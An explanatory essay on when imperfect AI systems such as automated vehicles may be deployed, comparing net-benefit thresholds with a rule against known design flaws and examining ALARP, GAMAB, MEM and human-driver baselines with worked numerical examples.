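# Deploying imperfect AI: must known design flaws be removed first, or is it enough to be safer than people?

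## Two tests for deploying an imperfect machine

AI systems increasingly do work in which mistakes can kill, such as driving cars and reading medical scans. Both these systems and the people who did the work before them make mistakes, so makers and regulators have to decide how safe a system must be before its release. One test allows release once the system will cause less harm than the people it replaces. A second test forbids release while the system has a dangerous defect that its maker knows about and could remove, however good its overall record. The dispute is about what to do when a system passes one test and fails the other.

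Most of the argument concerns automated vehicles. Road deaths are common and governments count them, so few other occupations have such a clear human record to compare a machine with. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put that record at about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain. Every car in a fleet also uses the same driving software, so a fault recurs wherever the same circumstances do. Engineers can often trace the fault and repair every car with one software update, which is impossible with distracted human drivers.

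### Adding up the harm

A net-benefit threshold permits deployment when the machine's total expected harm is below that of the human activity it replaces, sometimes by a set margin. To estimate the total, engineers divide driving into scenarios, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. They consider only scenarios inside the operating domain, meaning the roads, hours, weather and situations in which the system may work. For each one, in the method of *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), they multiply how often the vehicle meets the scenario, how probable a crash then is, and how bad the consequences would be. The sum of these products is the machine's harm, H:

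H = Σ (exposure × crash probability × severity)

The test is then

H(machine) < k × H(human), with k equal to 1 or less,

where the human figure covers the same driving.

The number k sets how much safer than people the machine must be. At k = 1, any improvement is enough. A German government ethics commission took roughly this position in 2017, when it made the licensing of automated driving conditional on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The car industry calls this a positive risk balance. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have argued for releasing machines that are 10 percent safer than people, or k = 0.9. Ordinary people may want far more. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which a machine four to five times as safe as a human driver was merely tolerable, and broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement, or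 k = 0.01. That threshold is ninety times stricter than the one RAND's researchers proposed.

However large the required safety margin, safety in one situation can offset harm in another. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* illustrates this with an extreme case that he does not expect to occur. Every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. All 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that have just run a red light. The fleet passes the test for any k above 0.25. The total does not show that the deaths share a single pattern, which an engineer could investigate.

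### Going through the known flaws

Under a deontic design standard ("design standard" from here on), the maker must either remove each known flaw or keep the machine out of situations where the flaw appears. If even one known flaw remains unaddressed, the maker may not release the machine, however good its record is otherwise.

A known flaw is a pattern of dangerous behaviour that the maker has identified and traced to the design. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus but disregarded the back half, and the robotaxi drove into it. If nobody at the company had foreseen this, the fault became a known flaw only when engineers worked out the cause after the crash. The software was equally dangerous before and after they did so. A design standard therefore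 demands more of a maker who investigates than of one who does not, unless another rule requires makers to look for flaws.

The vehicle standard ISO 21448 contains such a rule. It covers hazards that arise without any part breaking, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions* (2024) attributes to gaps in the specification or limits in technical capability. The standard sorts hazardous scenarios into known and unknown. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the maker evaluates the known scenarios directly and must also show that the risk from unknown ones meets criteria set in advance. Because unknown scenarios cannot be listed, the evidence about them is indirect. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approval criteria of the robotaxi company Waymo,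 which include the rate at which new scenarios with a high potential for injury are found. A falling rate suggests that fewer remain but does not identify them.

Residual risk is a wider term. It means the risk that remains after the maker has taken the required safety measures. It includes both undiscovered failures and known limits that no redesign can remove. For example, no sensor has infinite range, and a parked lorry can hide a child from any of them. The design standard does not cover such limits, because it applies only to flaws that are both identified and avoidable. The German commission made a similar distinction when it accepted "technologically unavoidable" residual risks, provided the overall balance was positive. On a natural reading, that permission does not cover risks the maker could have avoided.

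So the design standard does not demand perfection, and it may even demand too little. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old, quick to react but poor at reading a situation, and has no specific technical fault to fix. If such cars replaced most of the city's drivers, the roads could become more dangerous, and a rule about identified defects would not prevent it. Engineers also have other rules for acceptable risk. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), GAMAB ("globally at least as good") and MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") alongside positive risk balance as grounds for acceptance under ISO 21448.

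### Consequences and duties

The dispute borrows its vocabulary from moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that the moral qualities of an act depend only on consequences. The word "deontic" comes from the Greek for duty, and philosophers apply it to any theory of what people must or may do. In the name of the design standard, it has the narrower sense of "deontological", which describes theories that hold some choices to be wrong however good their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) retells the stock example of a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs. If nothing else is at stake, a simple consequentialist has to approve of the killing. A deontologist can reject it while agreeing that it would save more lives.

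The net-benefit threshold has the form of a consequentialist rule and the design standard that of a deontological one, but the match is imperfect. The surgeon intends to kill, while a company that releases a car with a known flaw only foresees that some people will probably die. Many deontologists treat this difference as decisive, and hold that good enough consequences can justify harm that a person foresees or risks without intending it. Templeton, who worked on Google's early self-driving cars, discusses this difference in *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*. He once asked a friend whether 100 deaths in testing would be acceptable if deployment then saved a million people, and the friend firmly said no. Templeton replies that the friend is picturing the wrong kind of situation. He agrees that killing to save lives is wrong, but points out that societies constantly let people impose small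 risks on others for much smaller benefits, as when they license teenagers to drive or allow pizza deliveries. A deontologist who accepts this view could reject the design standard.

A consequentialist could also support a strict rule against known defects. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quotes Nidhi Kalra, one of the researchers behind the case for early release, warning that the backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and that this might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. If crashes from known defects are the most likely to provoke that backlash, the strict rule might save the most people in the long run.

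### A city with 100 road deaths a year

The two tests give different answers in the following example. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and a machine that could take over all the driving tomorrow would kill 60. Ten of those 60 deaths would result from a known flaw. Engineers could repair it in six months, whether or not the cars were on the road, and the machine would then kill 50 people a year.

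| | Deaths, first six months | Deaths, second six months | Total for the year | Of these, from the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, repair later | 30 | 25 | 55 | 5 |
| Wait for the repair | 50 | 25 | 75 | 0 |

Waiting costs 20 lives. Deploying at once kills five people through a flaw the maker knew about. Under a net-benefit threshold with k = 1 the machine passes, since 60 is less than 100, and the city should deploy. Under the design standard it should wait. (If the flaw appeared only in certain places or weather, the city could keep the machine out of those and use it elsewhere. The example supposes that it cannot.)

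A supporter of the net-benefit threshold finds the figure of 20 intolerable. During the wait the city loses, on balance, one more person every nine days while a safer driver goes unused. Goodall, in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), considers deaths of this kind perhaps the strongest objection to ethical research that slows automation down. Templeton estimates that a single day's delay worldwide adds 1.5 billion "micromorts", or one-in-a-million chances of death, which comes to 1,500 expected deaths. He assumes that a day lost at the start also pushes back full adoption by a day, which he admits is only approximately true. These victims are also easy to overlook, because they die in ordinary crashes blamed on ordinary drivers, and no report will connect their deaths with the decision to wait.

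Supporters of the design standard cannot accept the five deaths, because the maker already knew what would cause them and was working on a fix. Koopman and Widen point out that a good record does not excuse a particular wrong in tort or criminal law: a person who has saved a thousand lives may not then commit one homicide. They also expect the public to react with hostility to systematic losses that a maker could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. Supporters of the design standard do accept the 25 deaths that the repaired machine causes in the second half of the year, because nobody knows how to prevent them.

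Changing the driver changes which crashes happen, so some of the five would have lived through the year had people kept driving. The five are therefore not a subset of the 75 who would have died anyway. The 20 is the difference in size between two largely separate groups of victims.

The result also depends on the margin. At k = 0.55 the city may accept no more than 55 deaths a year, so the unrepaired machine fails and the repaired one passes. The city should then wait under both the net-benefit threshold and the design standard. But a strict margin also gives up the 20 lives, so somebody who cares only about the number of deaths needs a further reason to adopt it, such as doubt about the estimate of 60.

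Favarò and colleagues at Waymo would object to this framing. They call the choice between aggregate statistics and evidence about behaviour in single events a false one, and think it is a mistake to present it as utilitarianism (the best-known kind of consequentialism) against deontology. They argue that a maker needs both kinds of evidence. They are right about the evidence, but the city already has both kinds, and they support different decisions. Their twelve approval criteria include no numerical targets, so their paper offers no way to tell which consideration should prevail.

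### When a design standard may yield

In its absolute form, the design standard would require the city to wait even if the repair took ten years and 400 people died because of the delay. Few people would defend that, and there are two ways to soften the rule.

One is to make an exception when removing a flaw is impracticable. The European Union's AI Act, quoted here from the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires makers of the systems it classes as high-risk to eliminate or reduce the risks they have identified "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall. Such a rule excuses a maker who has no technical means of removing a flaw, but it doesn't excuse the city, because the repair is feasible and takes six months.

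The rule can also allow an exception when obeying it would lead to very large losses. Philosophers call this threshold deontology: a prohibition holds until the losses from obeying it pass some level, and beyond that level consequences decide. The city should deploy the machine if the threshold is 10 lives, but wait if it is 100. Critics reply that any such number is arbitrary and gives odd results in cases close to it. For example, if the threshold is 25 lives and the repair takes six months, waiting leads to 20 deaths and the prohibition stands. If the repair takes eight months instead, waiting leads to nearly 27 deaths, so the slower repair makes it permissible for the maker to release the flawed machine.

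A sliding threshold, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong, avoids this result. The city might deploy only if waiting would lead to more than a certain number of extra deaths for each person the flaw would kill. In the example that ratio is 20 to 5, or four to one, however long the repair takes. But such a rule comes close to being weighted consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also observes. If each death from the known flaw counts as w ordinary deaths, deploying counts as 50 + 5w deaths and waiting as 75, so the two are equal when w is 5. The plain net-benefit threshold sets w at 1, and the absolute design standard in effect makes it infinite. Anyone who takes a position between these two and would still have the city wait must hold that a death from a known flaw is at least five times as bad as any other road death.

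## The ALARP, GAMAB and MEM rules for acceptable risk

ALARP, GAMAB and MEM, three of the rules that ISO 21448 offers to vehicle makers, come from older industries such as mining and railways. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) reports that railways mainly used ALARP in Britain, GAMAB in France and MEM in Germany. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that each rule needs a benchmark. For ALARP it is the cost of making the system safer, for GAMAB an existing system, and for MEM the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.

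### ALARP and gross disproportion

Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), whoever runs a dangerous system must keep reducing each risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test comes from an English court case. A miner named Edwards died when an underground roadway section collapsed on him, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Government of Barbados' *Reasonably Practicable* recounts the Board's reply that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive. The Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of such roadways. An owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not "reasonably practicable", a narrower term than "physically possible", according to a case summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr (2017).

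Lord Justice Asquith explained the term in the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The law excuses the owner only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. An owner therefore loses if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk. The owner also bears the burden of proof, so the victim wins a doubtful case.

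The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, built a general framework around this test. It published an early version, on the risks of nuclear power, in February 1988. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the division into three regions of risk to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE set out the full framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. Its inspectors still use this approach, according to HSE's web page on the document, updated in July 2024.

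| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | The operator must make each risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE seldom asks for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

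The limits apply to the combined risk from all hazards. Nicholls, who writes on industrial risk targets, warns that an engineer has to adapt them before applying them to a single accident scenario. HSE calls them guidelines and says they "rarely bite". Even in construction, only about 1 in 21,000 British workers was killed at work in 1999–2000. Most of the framework's practical effect comes from the duty to reduce tolerable risks further.

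A low average risk doesn't end that duty. In the late 1990s, gas incidents killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants in much greater danger, and HSE responded with firm enforcement. Similarly, if good practice is to fit a guard over a machine's moving parts, HSE's policy is that the guard must be in place however briefly the machine runs, and the owner cannot argue that an accident was unlikely.

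Simon Burton, then an engineer at Bosch, applies this reasoning to cars in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020). He imagines an automated car that is unusually likely to misclassify highway construction workers and drive into them. Most stretches of highway have no such workers, so the fault would barely change the fleet's accident rate, but Burton doubts that a court or the public would tolerate it. He thinks makers have a duty to minimise any risk that a more rigorous development process could avoid, however unlikely the event.

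ALARP is therefore close to a design standard with an exception for cost. This exception makes it more lenient than the EU AI Act's test of technical feasibility, because a repair can be feasible but cost so much that ALARP does not require it.

### A repair that costs £20 million

To compare a cost with a risk, HSE puts a price on reducing the risk. In 2001 it valued preventing one death at about £1 million, a figure it took from the appraisal of road schemes. The figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a life is worth £1 million. If 100,000 people each pay £10, they spend £1 million and can expect one fewer death among them. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

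ALARP then requires a measure whenever

cost ≤ d × deaths prevented × value of preventing one death

where d is the disproportion factor. Suppose a repair to a fleet of automated cars costs £20 million and prevents five deaths, which the regulator values at £2 million each. The benefit is £10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets d at 1 and rejects the repair. If d is 3, the maker has to spend up to £30 million, so the repair is compulsory.

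HSE does not fix the factor in its 2001 document. It wants a "transparent bias on the side of health and safety", and leaves the size of the bias to be argued from the circumstances of each case. The result depends just as much on the value given to a prevented death. At HSE's own figure of £1 million, the repair would bring a benefit of only £5 million and would no longer be required at a factor of 3. Two people who both accept ALARP can therefore disagree about whether a particular flaw must be removed, even if both calculate correctly.

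HSE limits what a maker may count as a cost. The maker can include installing and running the safety measure, and any production it loses as a result, but it must subtract savings such as reduced damage to property. It cannot include the price of a luxury version if a standard one would work as well. Whether the maker can afford the measure is also irrelevant, so a start-up close to bankruptcy must make the same repairs as a rich competitor.

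The duty to fix software flaws becomes heavier as a fleet grows, because writing and testing a repair costs about the same for 1,000 cars as for 10,000 but prevents about ten times as many deaths in the larger fleet. If the £20 million repair prevents five deaths in the full fleet, it would prevent half a death in a fleet one-tenth the size. The benefit would be £1 million, and even ten times that is less than the cost, so the repair would not be required. A maker could therefore lawfully leave a flaw in a small pilot fleet but have to remove it before expanding.

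### Counting the deaths caused by delay

In the city with 100 road deaths a year, the engineers are already working on the repair, and ALARP would oblige them to finish it. The harder question is whether ALARP also requires the maker to keep the cars off the road for the six months the work takes.

Waiting would prevent the five deaths the known flaw would cause. It would also fail to save 25 people, because human drivers kill 50 people in six months and the machine, apart from its flaw, would kill 25. If those 25 lives count towards the sacrifice, the sacrifice is five times as large as the risk. A disproportion factor of 3 would let the maker deploy, and a factor of 10 would make it wait. The factor has the same role as the weight w in the previous section, which also had to reach 5 before waiting became the better choice.

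HSE discusses a similar problem on the railways, where a fare rise may lead some passengers to switch to cars and die in crashes. HSE does not expect the train operator to count these deaths, because the operator controls only one of the many things that affect how people travel and could not predict the overall result. But HSE considers it "quite proper for Government" to take them into account. By analogy, a car maker could ignore deaths caused by human drivers, while a transport ministry could count them. ALARP might then oblige the maker to wait even though the ministry had good reason to want the cars on the road.

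The analogy with the train operator holds only in part. A train operator cannot tell how many passengers its fares will deter, or how they will travel instead. The maker in the example knows that its cars would replace all the city's drivers, and it has an estimate of the lives they would save. So one of HSE's two reasons for leaving outside deaths to the government does not apply to the maker. The other still applies, because the maker does not control the people who would otherwise be driving.

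In *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, Menon and Alexander (2018) consider a bolder argument, "long-term risk benefit", in which a maker accepts a higher risk for a while because introducing the system early should save more lives in the end. They allow this only with an explicit justification, and only as a refinement of other ways to balance risks, since the maker may be unable to show that the risk is ALARP in the short term. The city is an easier case because total deaths fall from the first day.

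A disproportion factor is also hard to justify here. Asquith's scale usually weighs money against somebody's safety, so it is natural to give safety extra weight. When there are lives on both sides, the same extra weight favours people the machine would kill over people drivers would kill. Nothing in ALARP justifies that preference, and without a justification the factor should be 1 and the city should deploy while the engineers finish the repair.

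### GAMAB and the missing predecessor

Under GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), as Knochenhauer and colleagues quote it, the risk of a new railway or similar guided system must be "globally at least as good" as that of any comparable system already in service. This is nearly the same as a net-benefit threshold with k = 1, except that a tie also passes. Knochenhauer and colleagues nonetheless read "at least" as an implicit call for progress.

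"Globally" refers to the system's risks taken together. A supplier may let one risk increase if it reduces others enough to compensate. Koopman's imaginary fleet, which kills 10,000 children in school zones and nobody else, would easily pass GAMAB because human drivers kill four times as many people.

The European railway standard EN 50126 and its international counterpart, IEC 62278, describe GAMAB alongside ALARP and MEM. (IEC (2025) has since replaced the international standard with a two-part edition.) A companion report for signalling engineers, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), leaves the choice between such criteria to national and European law. It also explains that GAMAB can save work, because an engineer who uses ALARP or MEM has to estimate how many people the new system will kill. With GAMAB, the engineer can instead use the existing equipment's rate of dangerous failures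 as the limit for the new equipment.

In practice the comparison can be difficult even with good records. When European railways wanted a common safety target for automatic train control, the German and French railways each worked one out from the performance of their existing systems. Their results differed widely, and an independent committee found that they had calculated them differently. The two sides then agreed on two dangerous failures per billion hours for each train, or one in about 57,000 years of continuous running. Knochenhauer and colleagues observe that this figure came from negotiation rather than from applying GAMAB, though both studies had started from that principle.

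GAMAB also has the faults of whatever benchmark it uses. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) makes this point about the European method for assessing changes to railways, which assumes that the existing situation is safe. That assumption is doubtful for road traffic, and the benchmark varies by country. American drivers travel about 74 million miles for each death, so a fleet 10 percent safer would travel about 82 million. British drivers already travel 192 million. The fleet would pass in the United States, but if it performed no better in Britain, it would cause more than twice as many deaths per mile as the drivers it replaced there.

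Engineers also disagree about whether an automated car has a predecessor. One view is that it replaces a human driver, so it should be compared with human driving. Burton, in his University of York article, writes that it could "easily well be argued" instead that automated driving is a fundamentally new technology, because it takes over a decision that no earlier machine made and brings new classes of risk. GAMAB would then have no existing system to compare it with, and the maker would need another rule.

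Published definitions do not settle the matter. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes GAMAB as a comparison with "existing or previous systems" and uses the term "positive risk balance" for the comparison with human-driven vehicles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* distinguishes GAMAB from the similar GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "globally at least equivalent"). GAME can use statistics from the market where the product will be sold, whereas GAMAB uses the acceptance criteria of comparable, established systems. If so, an automated car should match automated cars that regulators have already approved, which leaves no basis for comparison for the first one.

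The comparison with human drivers seems right for the narrow question of whether people will be safer. The cars use the same streets, and a pedestrian who crosses in front of one would otherwise have crossed in front of a driver. Machines fail in new ways, which is a reason not to rely on this comparison alone, but does not make it meaningless. In medicine there may be no predecessor at all. Menon and Alexander mention diagnostic machines for remote places that have no doctors, where the alternative is no diagnosis.

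The dispute matters much less once one automated fleet is running, because the next fleet has an obvious predecessor to be compared with. In the city, a second company would have to match the first machine's 60 deaths a year, or 50 once that machine was repaired. GAMAB is weakest at the first deployment, when human drivers are the only available benchmark.

### MEM and the limit on added risk

MEM ("minimum endogenous mortality") sets a limit without reference to any earlier system. Endogenous deaths are those from natural causes such as illness. In well-developed countries they are rarest between the ages of 5 and 15, at about 2 in 10,000 a year by the figure that Knochenhauer and colleagues give. The rule assumes that each person is exposed to 20 technical systems at once, of which the railway is one, and allows each system one-twentieth, or 5 percent, of the natural rate:

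2/10,000 × 5% = 1/100,000 per person per year

All 20 systems together could therefore double a child's risk of death, but no single system could add much to it. The limit for each system, spread over every hour of the year, is about one death per billion person-hours.

The derivation is less precise than it looks. Nobody counted the 20 systems, and a rule that assumed 10 would allow each twice as much risk. The natural death rate also depends on living conditions, so a country with worse child health could justify more dangerous trains, and the limit should fall as medicine improves. HSE's tables show that 145 of every million British boys aged 5 to 14 died in 1999, and 115 of every million girls, accidents included. The average is about 130 in a million. Five percent of that is 6.5 in a million, about a third less than the standard limit.

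MEM's main advantage is that it protects individuals regardless of the benefit to everyone else. HSE calls such rules "equity-based", because they assume that everybody has an unconditional right to some level of protection. The upper limits in HSE's own framework are also equity-based. MEM's weakness is that it does not count the danger a new system removes. A railway that kills 2 in 100,000 people a year fails even if it replaces a road that killed 20 in 100,000.

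Railway engineers can apply stricter limits to systems that might kill many people in one accident. CENELEC provides for "risk aversion factors", which give extra weight to avoiding catastrophes. Other industries set numerical limits. One criterion that oil companies have used on the Norwegian continental shelf allows accidents that kill N or more outsiders no more than once in 100 × N years, which means at most once in 1,000 years for 10 or more deaths and once in 5,000 years for 50 or more. HSE proposes the same limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths at a major industrial site.

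Car crashes rarely kill more than a few people, so these limits would hardly affect an automated fleet if each crash counted separately. But a faulty software update could cause hundreds of crashes across the fleet in one morning. Criteria written for a single explosion or derailment leave it unclear whether those crashes would count as one accident or hundreds.

### One fleet under all three rules

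About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or 12 in every 100,000. Suppose an automated fleet that is 10 percent safer takes over all the driving. It would kill 36,000 people a year, or 10.8 in 100,000. Suppose also that its engineers have found the flaw described above, which causes five of those deaths and costs £20 million to repair.

| Rule | Comparison | Result | Effect of the known flaw |
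|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 36,000 deaths against 40,000 | Passes | None: the fleet passes with or without the repair |
| MEM | 10.8 in 100,000 against 1 in 100,000 | Fails by a factor of almost 11 | None: the fleet fails with or without the repair |
| ALARP | Each risk against the cost of reducing it | Depends on whether any practicable repair remains | The maker must repair it if the disproportion factor is 2 or more |

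GAMAB compares the fleet's total with the total for human drivers, and five deaths in 36,000 are too few to change the result. The known flaw matters only under ALARP, which deals with risks one at a time. Under ALARP, the maker must repair the flaw even though the fleet as a whole is safer than people, and would still have to if the fleet were ten times safer.

MEM can forbid a fleet to expand even when each extra mile it drives would make the roads safer. Human driving exceeds the MEM limit by a factor of 12, so a fleet would have to be 12 times as safe as American drivers before it could do all the driving. A fleet about 10 percent safer than those drivers could pass if it did only about 9 percent of the driving, because it would then add 1 in 100,000 to the average person's yearly risk. At that size it would save around 370 lives a year, against 4,000 if it did all the driving. A limit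 on the risk one system may add makes sense for a new railway that brings a new danger, but it works badly for a machine that replaces a source of danger people already face.

HSE's framework also limits total risk, and the fleet narrowly exceeds that limit. The British limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000, and the fleet kills 10.8 in 100,000. A fleet 17 percent safer than American drivers would meet it. Strictly applied, the limit would rule out the 10-percent-safer fleet and leave Americans with human drivers, who exceed it by more. HSE makes an exception when there are exceptional reasons to keep an activity, which would presumably apply here, and its limits have no legal force in the United States anyway. But the example shows that ALARP's upper limit can conflict with saving lives for the same reason that MEM can.

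ALARP has the opposite problem on safer roads. In Britain, road accidents of all kinds killed about 1 person in 16,800 in 1999, or 6 in 100,000. A fleet that killed 9 in 100,000 would be within HSE's limit, and if its maker had already made every reasonably practicable repair, it could satisfy ALARP while killing 50% more people than the drivers it replaced. HSE's separate principle that standards should improve, or at least not fall, counts against such a fleet, but HSE qualifies it with "whenever possible", whereas GAMAB rules out the fleet entirely.

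A maker's choice of rule can decide whether it may deploy. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report commissioned by the British Department for Transport, recommends against a single numerical threshold and would let makers argue case by case from ALARP, GAMAB or positive risk balance. In *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues find references to ALARP in two industry standards, UL 4600 and PAS 1881, but report that positive risk balance is attracting more attention. UN and EU vehicle rules use human driving as a baseline for deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025).

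If the maker of the American fleet could choose the rule, it would choose GAMAB and could leave the £20 million repair undone. *Risk Management Core* (2023) allows several acceptance criteria at once, so engineers may have to evaluate the same risk more than once. If a regulator required both GAMAB and ALARP, the maker would have to repair the flaw, and the British fleet that killed more people than human drivers did would stay off the road.

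## What counts as safer than a human, and how it is measured

Both a net-benefit threshold and, at a first deployment, GAMAB need a human baseline, which is the rate at which the people the machine would replace cause harm. That rate can vary several-fold depending on which drivers, roads, cars and crashes a researcher includes, so the choice of baseline can determine whether a machine passes.

### Which human driver

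The simplest baseline is the average driver's crash rate, which is the number of crashes in an area divided by the miles people drive there. That average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Goodall (2021) remarks in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a machine with the average crash rate is "somewhere between drunk and sober".

Goodall proposes a stricter baseline, the "model driver", who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Police records cannot supply this driver's crash rate, because they cover the crashes of distracted people but not the miles those people drive safely. He turned instead to an American study that had recorded more than 3,500 drivers over three years and 30 million miles. Its analysts examined 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. By Goodall's calculation, model driving made up 18.7 percent of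 the ordinary driving but only 12.3 percent of the crashes. The average driver therefore crashes 18.7 / 12.3, or about 1.5, times as often per mile:

20.2 crashes per million miles ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13.5 crashes per million miles

The model driver crashes 33 percent less than average. Nearly all of that difference comes from paying attention; excluding only drunk driving lowers the average crash rate from 20.2 to 20.1. These figures include low-speed bumps that cause no damage, so they don't show how many deaths sobriety would prevent. Some people drive more safely than the model driver. Drivers with a child in the back seat crashed only half as often.

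Choosing a baseline has the same effect as choosing k. To match the model driver, a machine must have no more than 0.67 times as many crashes as the average driver. A machine that is 20 percent safer than the average driver meets the average-driver baseline but not the model-driver one.

Waymo also uses a simulated driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo's engineers calculate how this driver would respond in a reconstructed emergency. NIEON has no crash rate per mile, because nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive. It can therefore serve as a baseline for one dangerous situation but not for a fleet's whole record.

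Robotaxis mostly compete with professional drivers, who might be safer than average. A report on New York City concluded that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the city's for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that finding. Waymo says no public data give crash rates for taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes, which would make the dispute hard to settle.

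Members of the public may also use their own driving as the baseline. Goodall describes a survey by Nees in which 81 percent of participants rated their own driving as safer than the median. The median participant wanted an automated car to be about nine percentile points safer than they rated themselves. The claim that the public requires a hundredfold improvement comes from a survey by Liu and colleagues. Goodall found that this survey gave participants crash and death rates for human drivers that were about a quarter of the true American rates, which may have biased their answers.

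### Roads, cars and weather

According to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. An automated fleet that drove only on the turnpike and had half the death rate of the most dangerous type of road might compare well with the statewide average, but its death rate would be about two and a half times that of human drivers on the turnpike.

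Human crash rates vary almost as much between cities. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

The right baseline can also change as a service grows. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes how this happened in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas where people crash less than the county average. After the commercial launch they moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate for the areas where they drove rose to more than 30 percent above the county average. Waymo now weights the human figures by where its cars drive.

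Researchers cannot correct for every difference in driving conditions. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages that do not separate night from day. Waymo's main cities also get little snow, so its record provides little evidence about driving in snow.

### Risk subsidy

A new robotaxi has better safety equipment than the average American car, which Koopman and Widen describe as a 12-year-old vehicle with outdated features. They call it a "risk subsidy" when the better equipment hides the harm done by a worse driver.

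Suppose people in ordinary cars cause 10 deaths per billion miles. In a new car with automatic emergency braking, a human driver causes 7 and a computer driver causes 9. The automated car then causes 10 percent fewer deaths than the ordinary fleet, but 29 percent more than the same car driven by a person. Its improvement over the fleet comes from the brakes, which prevent three deaths per billion miles, while the computer driver adds two.

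Koopman and Widen support the idea with a 2023 analysis by Goodall of a driver-assistance feature. Early adopters crashed an estimated 11 percent more often with the feature on than off, but still crashed much less often than the national fleet. The feature needed constant human supervision, so the figure does not apply directly to driverless cars.

The right comparison depends on what people would drive otherwise. If they would keep their old cars, the computer-driven car saves one life per billion miles. But if they could drive cars with the new brakes themselves, two more people die per billion miles when the computer drives instead. A net-benefit threshold that uses today's fleet as its baseline leaves out this second option.

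The help from automatic braking matters most when the claimed safety improvement is small. By Waymo's figures, automatic braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and these are about a quarter of all crashes. It could therefore prevent roughly 12 percent of all crashes. That could account for all of a 10 percent improvement, the margin RAND's researchers proposed, but not all of an 80 percent improvement.

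The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a more direct comparison over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 20 percent fewer claims than average, so vehicle age matters but explains little of Waymo's advantage.

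### How many miles a proof takes

Deaths are the most important harm to count, but they are so rare that they are also the hardest to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and her RAND colleague Paddock calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). A fleet no safer than people could get through n miles without a death by luck. To be 95 percent confident that luck is not the explanation, a researcher needs that probability to be no more than 5 percent:

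e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Goodall estimates that a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if two die, to about 580 million.

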